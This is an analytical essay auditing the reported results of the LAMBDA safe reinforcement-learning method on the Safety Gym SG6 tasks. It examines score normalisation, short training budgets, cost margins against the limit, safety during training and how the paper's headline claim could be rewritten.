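Hogewind and colleagues also divided by PPO's scores in the Safe SLAC paper. Safe SLAC's normalised return on the same task, DoggoGoal1, was so large that it made the other results hard to read, so they printed the comparison with LAMBDA both with and without that task and explained why. Authors could do the same when one score dominates an average.

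### What the short budget shows

As and colleagues compared the methods after 1 million steps on some tasks and 2 million on others, including PointButton1 and PointPush1. With Safety Gym's batch sizes, a baseline on a Point or Car task would have had about 33 policy updates after 1 million steps and 67 after 2 million. On DoggoGoal1, where the batches are twice as large, it would have had 17 or 33. Each is a small fraction of the number of updates in Safety Gym's own runs.

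The scores are therefore good evidence of how fast each method learns, but not of how good the baselines eventually become.

In slides for a 2022 conference talk, As and colleagues described LAMBDA as five to ten times more sample-efficient. They may have meant the ratio of training lengths, since Safety Gym used 10 million steps for Point and Car, and LAMBDA used 1 million or 2 million. A firmer measure would be the number of steps each method needs to reach a chosen return with its cost within the limit. That would give a separate ratio for each task except PointPush1, which LAMBDA never learned.

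#### Baselines at full length

In an appendix, As and colleagues also plot the baselines' results after training of the usual length, which many papers on fast-learning methods leave out. The plots have no printed values, but Ray and colleagues report averages for SG6 from full-length runs, in which TRPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.565 and almost no violation.

LAMBDA's scores need longer-trained references before anyone can set them beside these. Suppose the DoggoGoal1 reference is 38.76, and PPO's returns on the other five tasks would all rise by the same percentage with full training. If the rise is 16 per cent, LAMBDA's average is

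$$\frac{3.756 / 1.16 + 0.151}{6} \approx 0.565$$

which equals TRPO-Lagrangian's. PPO could easily gain more than 16 per cent from another 8 or 9 million steps, in which case the fully trained baseline would come out ahead. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that LAMBDA's large lead in the headline average would shrink or disappear.

Even a tie would be impressive evidence of sample efficiency, because LAMBDA would have matched the best safe baseline with a fifth or a tenth of the experience on the Point and Car tasks, and a far smaller fraction on Doggo.

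The evidence from DoggoGoal1 is particularly strong once the reference is set aside. Sikchi and colleagues tested five constrained methods on this task, including their own, and each ended with less than 1 per cent of PPO's return. LAMBDA reached about 15 per cent, with a mean cost within the limit. Ji and colleagues later got higher returns from CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian while meeting the limit, so older methods can also learn the task. But LAMBDA achieved its result in at most 2 million steps, from camera images.

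#### Evidence from later papers

Safe SLAC, a later method from Hogewind and colleagues, needed about 40 per cent more steps on PointGoal2 to match the return that LAMBDA had reached after 1 million. Both methods learn from images, so this comparison avoids the difference in inputs. After 2 million steps, Safe SLAC's return was higher than LAMBDA's published score. LAMBDA's return had levelled off before 1 million steps, though, so a longer run might not have helped it much.

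LAMBDA also takes more computing time per step. On the same hardware, 1 million steps of PointGoal1 took 13 hours and 20 minutes with LAMBDA and 10 hours and 14 minutes with Safe SLAC.

The other paper, *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), is less favourable to LAMBDA. It introduced CERL and compared it with LAMBDA and CPO on three Point tasks with more obstacles than usual. LAMBDA and CPO both took roughly 1.5 million steps to meet the cost limit, even though on-policy methods such as CPO usually need much more experience. If the researchers had stopped after 1 million steps, as on some SG6 tasks, they would have found LAMBDA unsafe. Because the paper has the same first author as the LAMBDA paper, poor tuning of LAMBDA is a less likely explanation for these results than it would be in a rival's paper.

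### Safety after training

LAMBDA's mean cost was within the limit of 25 on all six tasks, which is the strongest safety result in the paper. The normalised violation is correctly reported as 0, but the raw costs are more informative because they show that LAMBDA was fairly close to the limit on three tasks, at 23.1, 21.7 and 21.4.

With five runs, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the mean is the average plus 0.95 times the standard deviation between runs. The next table shows how similar the runs would have to be for the bound to stay below the limit.

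| Mean cost | Margin | Largest standard deviation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 23.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 21.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 21.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

With ten evaluation episodes per run, the five runs give only 50 episodes per task. If the cost of individual episodes has a standard deviation of 20, the average of 50 has a standard error of 2.8, even when all five policies are equally safe. This error is larger than the margin on the first task.

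Such an interval can be wide. In a more recent result, one of Milosevic and colleagues' methods had a mean cost of 23.3 on PointGoal after 3 million steps, with a confidence interval that extended 11.4 from the mean on its wider side. LAMBDA's runs may have been much more consistent, but the mean costs don't show whether they were.

Hogewind and colleagues criticise LAMBDA for the opposite reason. They argue that its pessimism about cost keeps it further below the limit than necessary, so it gives up return. This may be true on some tasks, but on the three with costs above 21, LAMBDA was already close to the limit, and a reader who wants firm evidence of safety would prefer a larger margin.

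LAMBDA's pessimism guards against errors in its model, but it doesn't directly limit the tail cost.

### Cost during training

LAMBDA was not safe while it learned. Its cost rate was above 0.025, the rate corresponding to the limit, on five of the six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's was too, so the problem isn't unique to LAMBDA.

On average, LAMBDA's normalised cost rate was 0.466 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.399. Both incurred less than half as much cost as PPO, but LAMBDA's rate was 17 per cent higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's. On these averages, Safety Gym's rules wouldn't rank LAMBDA above TRPO-Lagrangian if both met the limit. A claim of state-of-the-art constraint violation is fair for the finished policies but not for training.

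LAMBDA's defenders could reply that the cost rate is the wrong measure for a method that learns quickly. A short run tends to raise the cost rate, but it also gives the agent less time to do harm. Suppose TRPO-Lagrangian trains for 10 million steps at a cost rate of exactly 0.025. Its total cost is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.025 = 250{,}000$$

To do as much harm in 1 million steps, LAMBDA would need a cost rate of 0.25, or one unsafe step in four. In Safety Gym's plots for the SG6 tasks, even agents that ignore cost stay at around 0.2 or below.

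This is a good argument for someone who must train a robot in the real world and would stop once the policy was good enough. At equal numbers of steps, however, TRPO-Lagrangian caused less harm.

### The summary figure

The paper's first figure summarises the results on a scale set by the best and worst methods in the comparison. This scale shows the order of the methods, but not whether any of them is good. A method's cost rate can look good because it is close to the best one, even though the best method also broke the limit during training.

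The figure also doesn't show the role of DoggoGoal1. A reader can find it only by dividing the raw return in the appendix by the normalised one and noticing that PPO's reference is close to 1. This audit was possible only because As and colleagues printed both sets of scores.

### Rewriting the claim

The audit supports the claims that LAMBDA has strong sample efficiency and that it met the limit on average after training. It doesn't support the broader readings that LAMBDA earns 1.5 times as much reward as a properly trained PPO agent, learns more safely than the baselines, or would beat them after full training.

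A headline that fits the evidence would be:

LAMBDA used the same settings on all six SG6 tasks and trained for 1 or 2 million steps, depending on the task. Its mean episode cost over five runs was within the limit of 25 on every task, but it did not learn PointPush1. On five of the six tasks, it had the highest return of any method that met the limit after the same amount of training, although it learned from camera images and the baselines used sensor readings. On three tasks, its mean cost was between 21.4 and 23.1, which is too close to the limit for five runs to be conclusive. Its cost rate during training was above 0.025 on five of the six tasks.

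This version leaves out the average return, because changing one reference value can move it from 1.526 to 0.651. It also doesn't count the tasks on which LAMBDA was safe with 95 per cent confidence. For that, As and colleagues would need to add an upper bound for each task, and for the full standard they would also need the tail cost on the worst task. They could calculate both without new training if they kept the cost of every evaluation episode.
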